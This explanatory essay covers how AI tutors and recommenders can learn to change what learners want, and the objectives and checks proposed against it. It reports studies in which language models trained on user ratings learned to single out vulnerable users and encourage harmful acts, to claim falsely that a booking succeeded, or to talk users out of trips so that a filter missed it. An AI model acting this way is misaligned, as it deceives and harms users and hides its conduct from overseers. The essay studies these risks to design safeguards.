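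Krueger and colleagues built a small test to show how easily this protection can fail. In each round, a program chooses to "defect" or "cooperate". Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round, so a program that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the programs to count only the present round's points, so the programs should have defected, and with simple training they almost always did.

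The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Copies that had cooperated in one round started the next with an advantage, so the procedure tended to keep them. This selection revealed the hidden incentive without any change to the scoring rule.

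A company could do something similar without meaning to. If it gives twenty versions of a tutor to different groups of students and each month keeps the versions with the highest ratings, it will tend to keep those whose students have become easier to please, even if every version plans only one exercise ahead. In small tests, Krueger and colleagues largely prevented this effect by rotating the programs between environments, so that a program rarely benefited from changes it had made.

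The rotation did not work well in their larger simulation, a news site where reading about a topic made users more interested in it. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner there, but users' interests also shifted faster and further. When programs with the same accuracy were compared, population-based training caused extra change only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker programs had not learned to improve their accuracy by shifting users' interests. The researchers built the users' changing interests into the simulation, so the results show how a training method can exploit such changes but not how easily real people change.

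### Whose wants should count

If an agent can change what a learner wants, "give learners what they want" is no longer a complete objective. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to describe this problem. It uses θ for everything about a person that affects how they judge events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. As in the earlier decision problem, the agent's actions change both the task and the person, but now each θ has its own reward function R_θ. A student can therefore judge a lesson good in September and judge the same lesson bad in June, and the designer has to decide which reward function to use to evaluate it.

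Suppose a student wants to write better essays, and each week the agent sets either an essay or a quiz. At first the student values an essay week at 2 and a quiz week at −1. One week of quizzes permanently changes these values to 0 for an essay week and 3 for a quiz week. The agent could add up the value of every week using the student's initial preferences, the preferences the student has when each week begins, or the preferences the student ends up with.

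| Wants used to judge every week | Essays, 3 weeks | Quizzes, 3 weeks | Essays, 10 weeks | Quizzes, 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 6 | −3 | 20 | −10 |
| Current at the time | 6 | 5 | 20 | 26 |
| Final | 6 | 9 | 20 | 30 |

Essays are better by the learner's initial wants, however long the course lasts, and quizzes are better by the final wants. By current wants, essays are better in a short course, but quizzes are better in any course longer than four weeks because there is enough time to make up for the unpleasant first week. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a person whose wants can change from one set to another but not back. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, an agent that uses current wants and plans far enough ahead will change the person's wants.

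They argue that existing systems involve an implicit choice about which of a person's wants to use. Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to using current wants, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Language models trained on human feedback in the usual way come closer to using final wants, because people judge a reply after it may have influenced them.

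An agent judged by the student's initial wants gains nothing merely by making the student easier to please. But if a student starts out convinced that mathematics is not for them and asks to avoid it, the agent will avoid it permanently. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Judging by initial wants can also lead the agent to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. An agent that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there while he is miserable.

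Making the agent plan only a short way ahead doesn't fully solve the problem either. A misleading headline earns a site clicks today but loses readers' trust later, so only an agent that plans ahead has a reason to avoid it. A tutor rated after each exercise could get a better rating by giving away the answer. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each could either encourage unwanted influence or make the agent so cautious that it might do nothing.

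### Language models that single out users

Such incentives matter more if ordinary training leads models to act on them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The training started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

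In one setting, simulated users told the model about harmful things they were tempted to do, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded good advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from what they said about themselves and encouraged them, while still advising everyone else appropriately. By telling the groups apart, a model can win the approval of both, which it could not do if it treated all users alike.

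A tutor rated by its students could develop the same pattern if most students gave high ratings for explanations but a few gave them for finished homework. It would teach most students but do the homework for those few. If they were 2% of the students and each scored 20 points lower on the final exam as a result, the average score would fall by only 0.4 points.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but this had little effect on the harmful replies, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. They also had another language model remove conversations that looked harmful before training. This often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the model had to book tickets with a faulty tool. Without the filter, the model learned to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it instead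 learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

Standard tests didn't reveal the targeting. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same on public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language as it had before training. Its written reasoning wasn't a reliable way to detect the targeting either, because the model almost always described its harmful replies as good for the user. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

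The main weakness of this evidence is that language models played the users, and the researchers decided which users would reward harmful replies. The experiments therefore suggest that a model can learn during training to find vulnerable users if they exist, but can't show how many real users would reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered a similar experiment with real people costly and ethically difficult. They cite instead a user study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead language models to mislead their human raters about whether an answer is correct.

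*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) summarises more direct evidence from real users. Sabour and colleagues gave chatbots hidden objectives, and the chatbots could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions even without instructions about which tactics to use. Those researchers supplied the objective, whereas in Williams and colleagues' experiments the harmful behaviour emerged from training on ratings. Neither group followed a system from training on real learners' ratings to harming those learners, so it remains uncertain how often this would happen in a school or an app.

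### Learners for whom the model is wrong

The models in Williams and colleagues' experiments harmed a minority because they identified it correctly. A teaching agent can also harm a minority by mistake, without gaining anything from it. For example, a tutor might use knowledge tracing with the earlier slip probability of 0.1, guess probability of 0.2 and learning probability of 0.2. A student who reads the questions in a second language has mastered the skill but misreads three questions in ten, so the right slip probability for this student is 0.3. If the tutor's estimate of mastery is 0.80 and the student gives a wrong answer, the estimate drops to 0.47, but with the right slip probability it would drop only to 0.68. A tutor that sends students back to earlier material when the estimate falls below 0.5 would make this student repeat work they have mastered.

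Average results can hide harm to a small group of students. If 95% of students gain 4 points from the tutor and 5% lose 10, the average gain is still 3.3 points, and the designer can truthfully report that the tutor works. An ordinary trial may also miss the harm. If 1,000 students are split evenly between two conditions, a 5% subgroup has only about 25 students in each. With that few, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. To detect smaller harms, designers would have to recruit more students from the groups for whom they suspect the tutor's model is wrong.

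The classroom evidence on unequal effects is thin. Bastani and colleagues planned in advance to test whether the chatbots affected some kinds of students differently, and found little or no sign that they did. Both chatbots narrowed the gap between students' scores during practice but did not narrow it significantly on the exam. A designer who looked only at practice scores would have concluded that the chatbots helped weaker students catch up. The larger gain for beginners in the Taipei trial was not conclusive either.

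### When changing a learner is manipulation

Every teacher changes people, and many learners want that. Someone may sign up for a poetry course hoping to enjoy poems that now bore them, or ask a coach to help them like running. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant. The figures in the essay example fit the poetry course equally well, with poems in place of quizzes and thrillers in place of essays. In this version, the agent that gets the reader through one dull week seems to have helped them. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, a formula that uses only those numbers can't distinguish a good change from a bad one.

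The important questions are therefore how the change comes about and how it affects the learner. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each of these criteria has exceptions, so the paper doesn't offer a single definition, but together they help to classify cases.

An incentive exists if influencing a person would raise the agent's reward in training. In the rating example, the tutor's choice of exercise affects the student's tastes, and those tastes affect the rating. The agent has intent, in the paper's limited sense, if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective. This definition doesn't imply that the agent has a mind, and the designer remains responsible for what it does. Intent is hard to establish in a language model because its model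 of the user is implicit. It should be easier to check in a tutor that plans with an explicit learner model, because an inspector could remove the predicted change in tastes from the calculation and see whether the tutor still chose the same exercise.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It matters because people can't consent to or resist an influence they don't notice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), however, warns that covertness is a useful proxy for manipulation but can mislead. Tian and colleagues' robot exaggerated its drift to help people learn. Participants did not report understanding the robot any better, so they may not have noticed the influence, yet it seems to have been harmless. Conversely,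 a course that openly deducts points for every missed day may still pressure students into practising when they need rest.

Judging whether an agent has harmed a learner requires a comparison. Carroll, Chan and colleagues reject comparing the learner with their initial state, because people change anyway and many changes are good for them. It is better to compare how the person fared with how they would have fared if the system had not acted. A control group makes this possible for a skill, as the students in Turkey who had only a textbook did, but no exam can establish whether a new taste is better than the old one.

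On this account, the poetry course is not troubling, because the reader asked for the change and knows the course is meant to produce it. The tutor that misjudges a second-language reader does harm, but it has no incentive to do so, and the designer should treat this as an error to correct. The slow language course is more serious, even though it doesn't change what students want, because the company profits from a delay that its students can't see. The tutor that lowers a student's standards to earn better ratings and the chatbot that encourages only its most dependent users both meet all four conditions.

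Cases are hardest when the learner approves afterwards. A student who has come to prefer quizzes may sincerely thank the agent, but the agent produced the preference behind that approval. Agreement given before the lessons is better evidence because the agent had not yet influenced it, although people can't agree to changes nobody has described to them.

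## Objectives that limit how the agent may change the learner

To discourage an agent from changing what learners want for its own gain, a designer can restrict its objective before training. The designer can limit which rewards the agent may add to a task, penalise changes in the learner, or give the agent no credit for certain changes. The designer can also reward the agent for widening what the learner is able to do, or let the learner provide the target. Researchers have tried added rewards and the objective of widening abilities on people, though not as safeguards on a teaching agent. They have tested the penalty for changing the learner and the no-credit objective only in simulation.

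### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Points and badges are an easy way to guide a learner, but they can change the learner's best strategy. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quote an early experiment whose designers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. The same can happen in a course. Suppose an app awards 3 points for moving on to the next lesson and nothing for going back, and the effort of each session counts as −1 point. A student who goes forward one lesson and back again uses two sessions and gains 3 − 2 = 1 point, and can repeat this indefinitely without finishing the course.

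Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each move from s to s′ the reward

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, let γ be 1 and let the potential rise by 3 with each lesson. Going forward earns 3 points and going back loses 3, so the points cancel and a round trip is worth −2, as it would be without them.

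The proof is short. With the added rewards, the long-run value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s):

new Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The ranking of the actions and the best policy therefore stay the same. (If γ is 1, the potential must also be zero once the task has ended.) Ng and his co-authors also showed that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all, can make a worse policy look best in some task.

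The potential Φ(s) can be any function of the state. Setting it to the true long-run value of each state is especially helpful to people, because the best action then also brings the highest immediate reward, so someone who looks only one step ahead will choose as well as a perfect planner.

Researchers tested this on people in four experiments published in 2019. In the first, online players flew a plane between six cities, and finding the best route required thinking four flights ahead. The median player without added rewards lost 18.75 points per round, while the median player with the ideal potentials gained 5. Potentials based on a rough estimate of value helped less. Another group received a bonus for each flight towards the most profitable city and no deduction for flying away from it. This bonus broke the rule above, made a bad shortcut look best, and did not improve scores.

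The third and fourth experiments used a to-do list. In the third, 111 people had ten days to finish five writing tasks and earn $20. The completion rate was 85% among those who saw points calculated from each task's contribution to the bonus, and 56% among the others. Giving every task the same number of points did not help. The calculated points helped almost entirely by getting people to start, since nearly everyone who completed one task completed the rest. In the fourth, people could also work on a second project that paid only $1. The share who did was 11% with the calculated points, 33% without points, and 42% with points that depended only on how long a task took.

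These experiments are good evidence that well-calculated rewards can help people act on a goal they already have. They are weaker evidence of a safeguard, because the researchers calculated the points from the participants' own pay and had no competing aim. The theorem also doesn't protect the learners who need the points. It guarantees that a perfect planner's best policy stays the same, but a perfect planner doesn't need them. A short-sighted learner picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus γΦ(s′), so whoever sets Φ can steer that learner anywhere. Suppose a game offers a lesson and a shop, neither of which gives an immediate reward, and the designer gives the shop a potential of 10 and the lesson a potential of 0. A planner ignores the 10 points because it will lose 10 on leaving the shop, while a short-sighted player chooses the shop.

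Such points may have less effect as the learner gains experience. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several reinforcement learning algorithms, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning as starting the learner with different expectations. A model-free learner of this kind would eventually correct misleading initial expectations, but a child with a phone might spend a lot of money before doing so.

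A larger gap for a teaching agent is that the theorem covers only changes to rewards and keeps the transitions fixed. In the earlier game with a green and a pink screen, the left button was the better choice because it led to the more valuable screen more often. An agent that swaps the odds makes the right button better without adding any reward. The KAIST agent in the two-stage game worked by changing such odds, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also assumes that the learner's own rewards stay the same. If points make a child who loved reading treat it as paid work, the child's own rewards have changed and the original problem no longer exists.

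Ideal potentials are also hard to calculate. *Optimal To-Do List Gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2020) notes that standard methods quickly become impractical as a person's projects and tasks multiply, and proposes a faster one. For a school subject, the designer would need to know the long-run value of every state of knowledge. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes a version for learners, called "optimal brain points", meant for educational games and online courses. It reports that people took on a difficult but more efficient skill, kept going through failure and mastered it.

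The theorem may be more useful when applied to the agent's reward instead of the learner's. In the earlier example, an agent rewarded for practice scores chose plan A, although plan B led to better results on the unaided test. If practice scores enter the agent's reward only as a potential, and the potential is zero at the end of the course, they cancel out over the whole course. The test result then determines which plan earns more total reward, so an agent that plans to the end of the course picks plan B. The agent still gets frequent feedback during training. But the guarantee no longer holds if the agent plans only a few exercises ahead.

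### Penalties on induced shifts

A more direct approach is to measure how far the agent has moved the learner and penalise the agent for that shift. Tian and colleagues instead penalised their robot for intervening, which usually made it stop once the simulated person had learned. A shift penalty applies to the change in the person, even if the agent did little to cause it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed such a penalty for systems that recommend content. They represent a person's preferences at step t as a list of numbers u_t and the item the person picks as another list x_t, and the product u_t · x_t is how much the person values the item. The shift is then

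D = Σ E[ u_t · x_t − ũ_t · x_t ]

where ũ_t stands for the preferences the person would have had under some baseline that the designer trusts. Suppose a student now values an easy quiz at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.2 under the baseline. That quiz adds 0.7 to the shift. In effect, the designer asks whether the person's earlier or undisturbed self would also have liked what the system is providing.

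Carroll and colleagues used two baselines. One is the person's initial preferences, which makes every later change suspect. The other is how those preferences would drift under random recommendations, which they call a natural shift. They reason that a system that stays close to a trusted baseline shouldn't do too much harm, and that designers should investigate one that strays far from it. They don't mean either baseline to define good change, and they accept that this approach will sometimes count harmless changes against a system.

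Nobody can observe what a person would have wanted under a different system, so the method has to predict it. The researchers trained a neural network on records of what people were offered and what they picked. At each step, the network outputs the preferences that would best explain the next choice. To predict the effect of a new recommender, they use the network to simulate a choice, add it to the person's history and repeat. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

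They then trained recommenders on simulated users, giving some of the recommenders an objective that weighted current preferences and both baselines equally. The table shows how each recommender's choices scored by each standard over ten steps.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
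| One step at a time, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| One step at a time, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead pleased users most when judged by the preferences it had given them, but slightly displeased them when judged by the preferences they started with. The penalty largely removed this gap but lowered the score under users' current preferences by about 30%. The one-step recommender also shifted users' preferences, though less, so looking only one step ahead is not a sufficient safeguard on its own.

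These figures are limited by their reliance on simulated users. The researchers made users more predictable when they held certain preferences, so that a recommender would gain by shifting users towards those preferences. Real learners may have more complicated preferences or give the agent less to gain. The learned network also overestimated the unpenalised planning recommender's total across the three standards, at 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. It still ranked the penalised version higher, but a designer who set a pass mark of 8 would have wrongly approved the unpenalised one.

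In teaching, the formula can also miss a shift. It counts shifts only through the items the person picks, so if a grammar tutor puts a student off novels and never offers one, D can be zero. A baseline of random exercises would also affect the learner, because a student who works through them for a term learns, gets bored and forms habits. A control group without the tutor would be a more natural baseline in a school, but it would show only what happens to the average student.

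### When learning itself counts as a shift

A teaching agent is meant to change people, unlike a recommender that maximises engagement, which may change them as a side effect. To see why this matters for the penalty, suppose the agent can follow plan A, follow plan B or not teach. Plan A raises a student's skill by 10 points and causes 1 point of unwanted shift, such as a growing dependence on hints. Plan B raises skill by 12 points and causes 6 points of unwanted shift. The agent's score is the skill gain minus L times the unwanted shift, where L is a weight that the designer chooses.

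| Plan | Skill gain | Unwanted shift | Score if only unwanted shift counts | Score if all change counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 − L | 10 − 11L |
| B | 12 | 6 | 12 − 6L | 12 − 18L |
| No teaching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only unwanted shift counts, plan A beats plan B when 10 − L is greater than 12 − 6L, or when L is above 0.4. Not teaching wins only when L is above 10. The designer therefore doesn't need to set the weight precisely, because any L between 0.4 and 10, a 25-fold range, selects the plan with little unwanted shift.

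Now suppose the designer penalises any change in the student's whole state from its starting point, so that the skill gain also counts as shift. The total shift becomes 11 for plan A and 18 for plan B. Plan A is now best only when L is between about 0.29 and 0.91, and above 0.91 the best policy is not to teach. When L is 1, which looks like a moderate choice, plan A scores 9 under the first version of the score and −1 under the second.

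Adjusting L can't fix the second version, because any weight heavy enough to rule out a large harm may also rule out a lot of learning. The designer has to separate the wanted change from the unwanted one, which requires a causal model. For example, a student may read more after a term with a reading tutor because reading has become easier, or because the student is afraid of losing a streak of daily badges. A record of pages read would look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, the designer needs to know what the student would do with the same skill but no badges.

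The designer also has to choose whose standard to use for which changes are unwanted. Suppose 5 of plan B's 6 points of shift are a growing enthusiasm for the subject, which the student welcomes but the parents consider a distraction. The figures in the table hold under the parents' standard, but under the student's, plan B causes only 1 point of unwanted shift, so it scores 12 − L and beats plan A at every weight. No measurement of the student would settle which standard the agent should use.

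### Ignoring influence through a chosen variable

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a causal model to remove the agent's incentive to change a chosen variable. The paper calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. One example is a person's political beliefs. The designer arranges the objective so that the agent gains nothing by changing those beliefs, which avoids having to define good ones.

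Write Z for the delicate variable, a for the action the agent is considering and ā for a default action. An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest expected value of

U(a, Z_a)

where U is the total reward and Z_a is what the delicate variable would become after action a. The path-specific objective replaces this with

U(a, Z_ā)

so that the agent evaluates each action as though the delicate variable would develop as it would have done under the default. The agent still gets credit for everything else the action achieves.

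This objective addresses the problem of a tutor that makes a student easier to please. Suppose the student would rate a hard exercise 6 today and an easy one 5, but the easy one would get the student used to easy work and raise tomorrow's rating from 6 to 9. An ordinary agent chooses the easy exercise because its ratings total 5 + 9 = 14, compared with 6 + 6 = 12 for the hard one. If the student's taste is the delicate variable and the hard exercise is the default, an agent with this objective values tomorrow at 6 in both cases. The easy exercise then totals 5 + 6 = 11 and the hard one still totals 12, so the agent chooses the hard one.

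Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. When the person's position is the delicate variable, the agent takes the long way, because it calculates the value of the short way as if the person were still there. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. Similarly, if a student came to like hard problems through a friend, a tutor of this kind could respond to that change, though it would have had no reason to cause it.

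The researchers also tested the objective in the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues. They treated readers' interests as delicate, but treated readers' loyalty to the site as something the programs could try to change, reasoning that a site may earn loyalty through good service. Interests drifted less than under ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. Rotating the programs between environments, the remedy that Krueger and colleagues had tried, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it later. However, some drift occurred even with random recommendations, because every simulated reader became more interested in whatever the site showed.

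The guarantee therefore covers the agent's incentive but not its effects. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method is safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They think this assumption might be reasonable for political beliefs, which already withstand pressure from many sides. The assumption is much less plausible for a seven-year-old's confidence in arithmetic. A tutor that picks exercises purely to build skill could destroy that confidence as a side effect, and the objective would give it no reason to avoid this.

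The calculation also needs a causal diagram, a measure of the delicate variable and a way to predict how that variable would develop by default. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effect that the objective refers to, because it combines the results of one action with the state of mind that would have followed a different action. The designer can calculate this effect in a simulator, but with human learners the result again depends on the learner model. The researchers suggest three defaults: what a trusted policy would lead to, a simple rule for how the variable tends to change, or the variable's present value. In the news site example, all three reduced the drift by similar amounts.

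In teaching, delicate variables often produce part of the learning. Suppose an agent can spend a lesson on drills, which add 4 points of skill, or on showing what algebra is for. The second lesson adds no skill directly, but it makes the student interested enough to practise at home and gain 7 points. If interest is delicate, the agent values the second lesson at 0 and chooses the drills. Otherwise, it is free to influence interest by any means that raises skill, including badges and flattery. The designer could give credit for interest that comes from understanding but not for interest that comes from badges, but then the causal diagram has to contain both routes. Nobody has shown that a learner model fitted to exercise records can distinguish them.

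### Rewarding the ability to reach many goals

An agent might avoid judgements about good and bad preferences if it simply made learners more capable of getting whatever they want. Researchers call a common measure of this capability empowerment. In its original form, empowerment is the greatest influence that a person's next n actions could have on where the person ends up:

C = max I(next n actions; resulting state)

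Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about the result from knowing the actions, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose those actions. If a player has two buttons and each always leads to its own screen, empowerment is 1 bit. If each button leads to its own screen 90% of the time and to the other button's screen 10% of the time, empowerment is 0.53 bits. If both buttons lead to each screen half the time, it is 0, because the player's choice makes no difference.

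An agent that maximised this measure in the two-stage game would make the transitions certain, as would an unrestricted agent that minimised the state prediction error. The player would have more control but might not know it, because the measure depends on what the buttons can do and would be 1 bit even for someone who didn't know which button leads where. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, discussed below, criticises the original measure for ignoring people's limited rationality in this way.

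Effective empowerment replaces the best possible way of choosing with the person's actual behaviour. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains it with two agents locked in separate rooms, where the one with a key has more effective empowerment even if it never leaves. The score can rise when the learner learns, which is an advantage for a teaching agent, but it can also fall. A player who presses each of two fully reliable buttons half the time scores 1 bit, while a player who has found the better button and presses it 90% of the time scores 0.47 bits. Unless the goals keep changing, a well-informed player can therefore score lower than one who presses at random.

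The most concrete test with people concerns help with programming. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained language models to finish the predictable parts of a program and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision. From each program in the training data, their method takes a starting point and the longest continuation that a language model considers likely enough:

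−log₂ p(continuation) < η

With η at 0.32, the value used in most of the simulations, the continuation needs a probability above about 0.80. If the model gives the next three pieces of code probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the running products are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.24, so the assistant learns to supply the first two pieces and leave the third to the programmer. The method does not need user ratings, and it does not infer what users are trying to build.

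The mathematical link to empowerment is loose because Ellis and colleagues replace the influence of the programmer's next action with the action's unpredictability, which is always at least as large. A beginner who types at random is unpredictable but has little influence over whether the program works. When an experienced programmer's next line is hard to guess, it is more likely to reflect a real decision.

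In simulations on 554 programming problems, with another language model as the programmer, the method beat every alternative the researchers tried. They then had 18 people spend 15 minutes with the trained assistant and 15 minutes with the same model without the new training, limited to short suggestions. Fourteen of them (78%) said they would rather use the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. But the trained assistant's suggestions were about half as long and much less frequent, so people may have preferred it because it interrupted them less, rather than because of the principle behind its training.

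The study did not measure learning, and the method could harm learners because the lines that a language model can easily predict are often the ones a beginner needs to practise. Suppose a student can solve 4 of 10 types of problem alone and 9 with an assistant. After a month with the assistant, these numbers are unchanged. After a month with a tutor that withholds help, the student can solve 7 alone. The assistant looks better if the designer measures ability while help is available (9 against 7), but the tutor looks better if the designer measures it without help (7 against 4). An empowerment objective for teaching should therefore count only what the learner can do after the agent has gone.

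In a classroom, making one student more capable can leave another with fewer options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures a person's loss of agency by the fall in their empowerment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives a single objective for a whole population from a set of principles, much as economists derive measures of social welfare. The objective combines people's power fairly across individuals and over time. It accounts for limited rationality and for whether people can attain goals, without trying to find out which goals they have. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) also tries to connect the original empowerment measure with what people can actually achieve.

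Even a perfect measure of a learner's open options would not show whether giving some up is good for the learner. A student who gives up four subjects to become a violinist has fewer options than before, but may be much better off. Someone has to decide when a learner should stop keeping options open, and the learner is the obvious person to do it.

### Targets that come from the learner

The simplest version is for learners to state the target before teaching begins. Write k_i for the learner's level in skill i and k*_i for the level the learner has asked for. The agent then tries to minimise

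Σ max(0, k*_i − k_i) + L × D

where the first term is the remaining shortfall and D counts only shifts that the learner has not asked for. If a language student at level 5 in speaking and 3 in writing asks for 8 and 3, the agent gains nothing from a writing lesson unless it also helps with speaking, even if the company has better writing lessons to sell. Because the target is fixed in advance, the agent can't improve its score by persuading the student to want something easier.

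Letting learners choose the target protects them only if they know enough to choose. Someone who has never read poetry can't specify the taste they hope to acquire, and a beginner may ask for vocabulary when pronunciation is the real obstacle. A target that never changes would also produce what Carroll, Foote and colleagues call reward lock-in. But if learners may revise their targets, the agent again has a reason to influence them. Suppose it earns 10 points when the student reaches the target, and the student has a 40% chance of reaching level 8 and a 90% chance of reaching level 6. Discouraging the student into choosing level 6 instead of level 8 would raise the agent's expected score from 4 points to 9. Treating the target as a delicate variable would remove this gain. The agent would value each lesson as if the target developed the way it would under a trusted default, and the student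 would remain free to change it.

The alternative is to infer the target from what the learner does. Ellis and colleagues describe the standard framework, the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one reward but only the person knows what it is. The machine keeps a probability for each possible goal θ and chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P(θ | what the person has done) × E[R_θ]

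where R_θ is the reward if θ is the true goal. They regard empowerment as a special case, in which a general measure of influence stands in for the unknown reward.

The inference depends on the agent's assumptions about how goals lead to choices, which are especially hard to get right for people who are still learning. Suppose a language student wants either to read or to speak, and the agent starts with equal probabilities. It assumes that a student who wants to read picks a reading exercise 80% of the time and one who wants to speak does so 20% of the time. After the student picks three reading exercises, the odds are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1, and the agent assigns a 98% probability to the student wanting to read. But a new student may not know what each exercise trains, and may pick reading exercises 80% of the time, whatever their goal, because they come first in the menu. The three choices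 are then no evidence about the goal, and the probability should still be 50%. The agent would give the student reading lessons, and the student's growing skill at reading would make later choices seem to confirm the inference.

An agent could instead estimate the student's goal and understanding together, but it would then have to infer both from the same few choices. It could make those choices more informative by moving the reading exercises to the bottom of the menu or by letting the student try each kind of exercise first. It could also ask the student about the goal. The researchers set the agent's target in the experiments by the KAIST laboratory, by Dezfouli and colleagues, and by Chung and colleagues, so the results don't show how well people choose their own targets or how often they would want to change them halfway through.

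## Checks by learners, teachers, tests and law

Learners can inspect the agent's model of them and overrule some of its choices, even if they did not set its target. Teachers, trials and regulators can add other checks. None of these checks depends on the designer having chosen a good objective.

### Letting learners see and decide

An open learner model shows learners the skill estimates that a tutor uses to choose their exercises, often as one bar per skill. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018) describes a tutor that asks students to rate their own knowledge before it shows them its estimate, using bars that grow or shrink after each problem. Students can compare the two ratings to correct their view of what they know or to notice that the tutor has misjudged them.

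Researchers tested this design in two classroom experiments with 302 seventh- and eighth-grade students learning to solve equations. In the smaller experiment, students who could see the model learned more. In the larger one, seeing the model made no significant difference overall, but it helped students who shared control over which problems came next. The model's estimates may be most useful when students can use them to make decisions.

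Even when learners can see an estimate, they may not be able to change it. In a comparison with learning dashboards, which display data about a student's work, Bodily, Kay and colleagues found that 81% of papers on open learner models described something interactive, against 31% of papers on dashboards. Being able to change an estimate would help the student who misreads questions in a second language. One wrong answer lowered the tutor's estimate of that student's mastery to 0.47. If the student could object and have two questions read aloud, answering both correctly would raise the estimate to 0.95, even before the tutor allowed for any learning from the practice. The tutor could then check the objection instead of taking it on trust, and the student wouldn't have to repeat a unit.

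This works for knowledge tracing but is much harder for a recurrent network, whose memory has no fixed meaning. An open learner model also doesn't show the teaching agent's objective, so the company with the slow language course could show every student accurate bars and still keep its objective hidden.

A research group at Tallinn University in Estonia is combining an open learner model with three modes of control. In the first, the AI system provides all the recommendations and guidance; in the second, it makes recommendations and the student makes the final decision; in the third, the student decides everything. According to ERR News' *Tallinn University researchers developing student-friendly AI algorithm*, nearly 700 eighth-grade students have tried three versions of a learning platform for the project, but none of those versions used AI. The group was still developing the three modes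 in 2026 and planned to test its algorithm in schools over the following two years, so there is no evidence yet on which mode works best.

Students may want control for reasons that conflict with learning. In *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery Shape Student Desires*, Borchers, Ooge and colleagues (2024) showed six middle-school students mock-ups of a mathematics app that gave them similar levels of control. Some versions also predicted how the student's skill-mastery bars would change if the next problem went badly, as usual or well. The students strongly preferred having control, and four often made choices to keep their bars from falling. One expected never to pick a skill again if the app predicted a drop. But two recognised that they might choose badly, and one thought the tutor should step in when a student picks something far too easy. Six interviews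 can't show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest what to look for in a larger study.

Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning*, simulated what happens when students choose this way. They fitted simulated learners to data from 261 students and tested eight rules for choosing a skill. The rule that minimised the worst possible loss of estimated mastery led to far more practice of skills the learner had already mastered than any other rule did.

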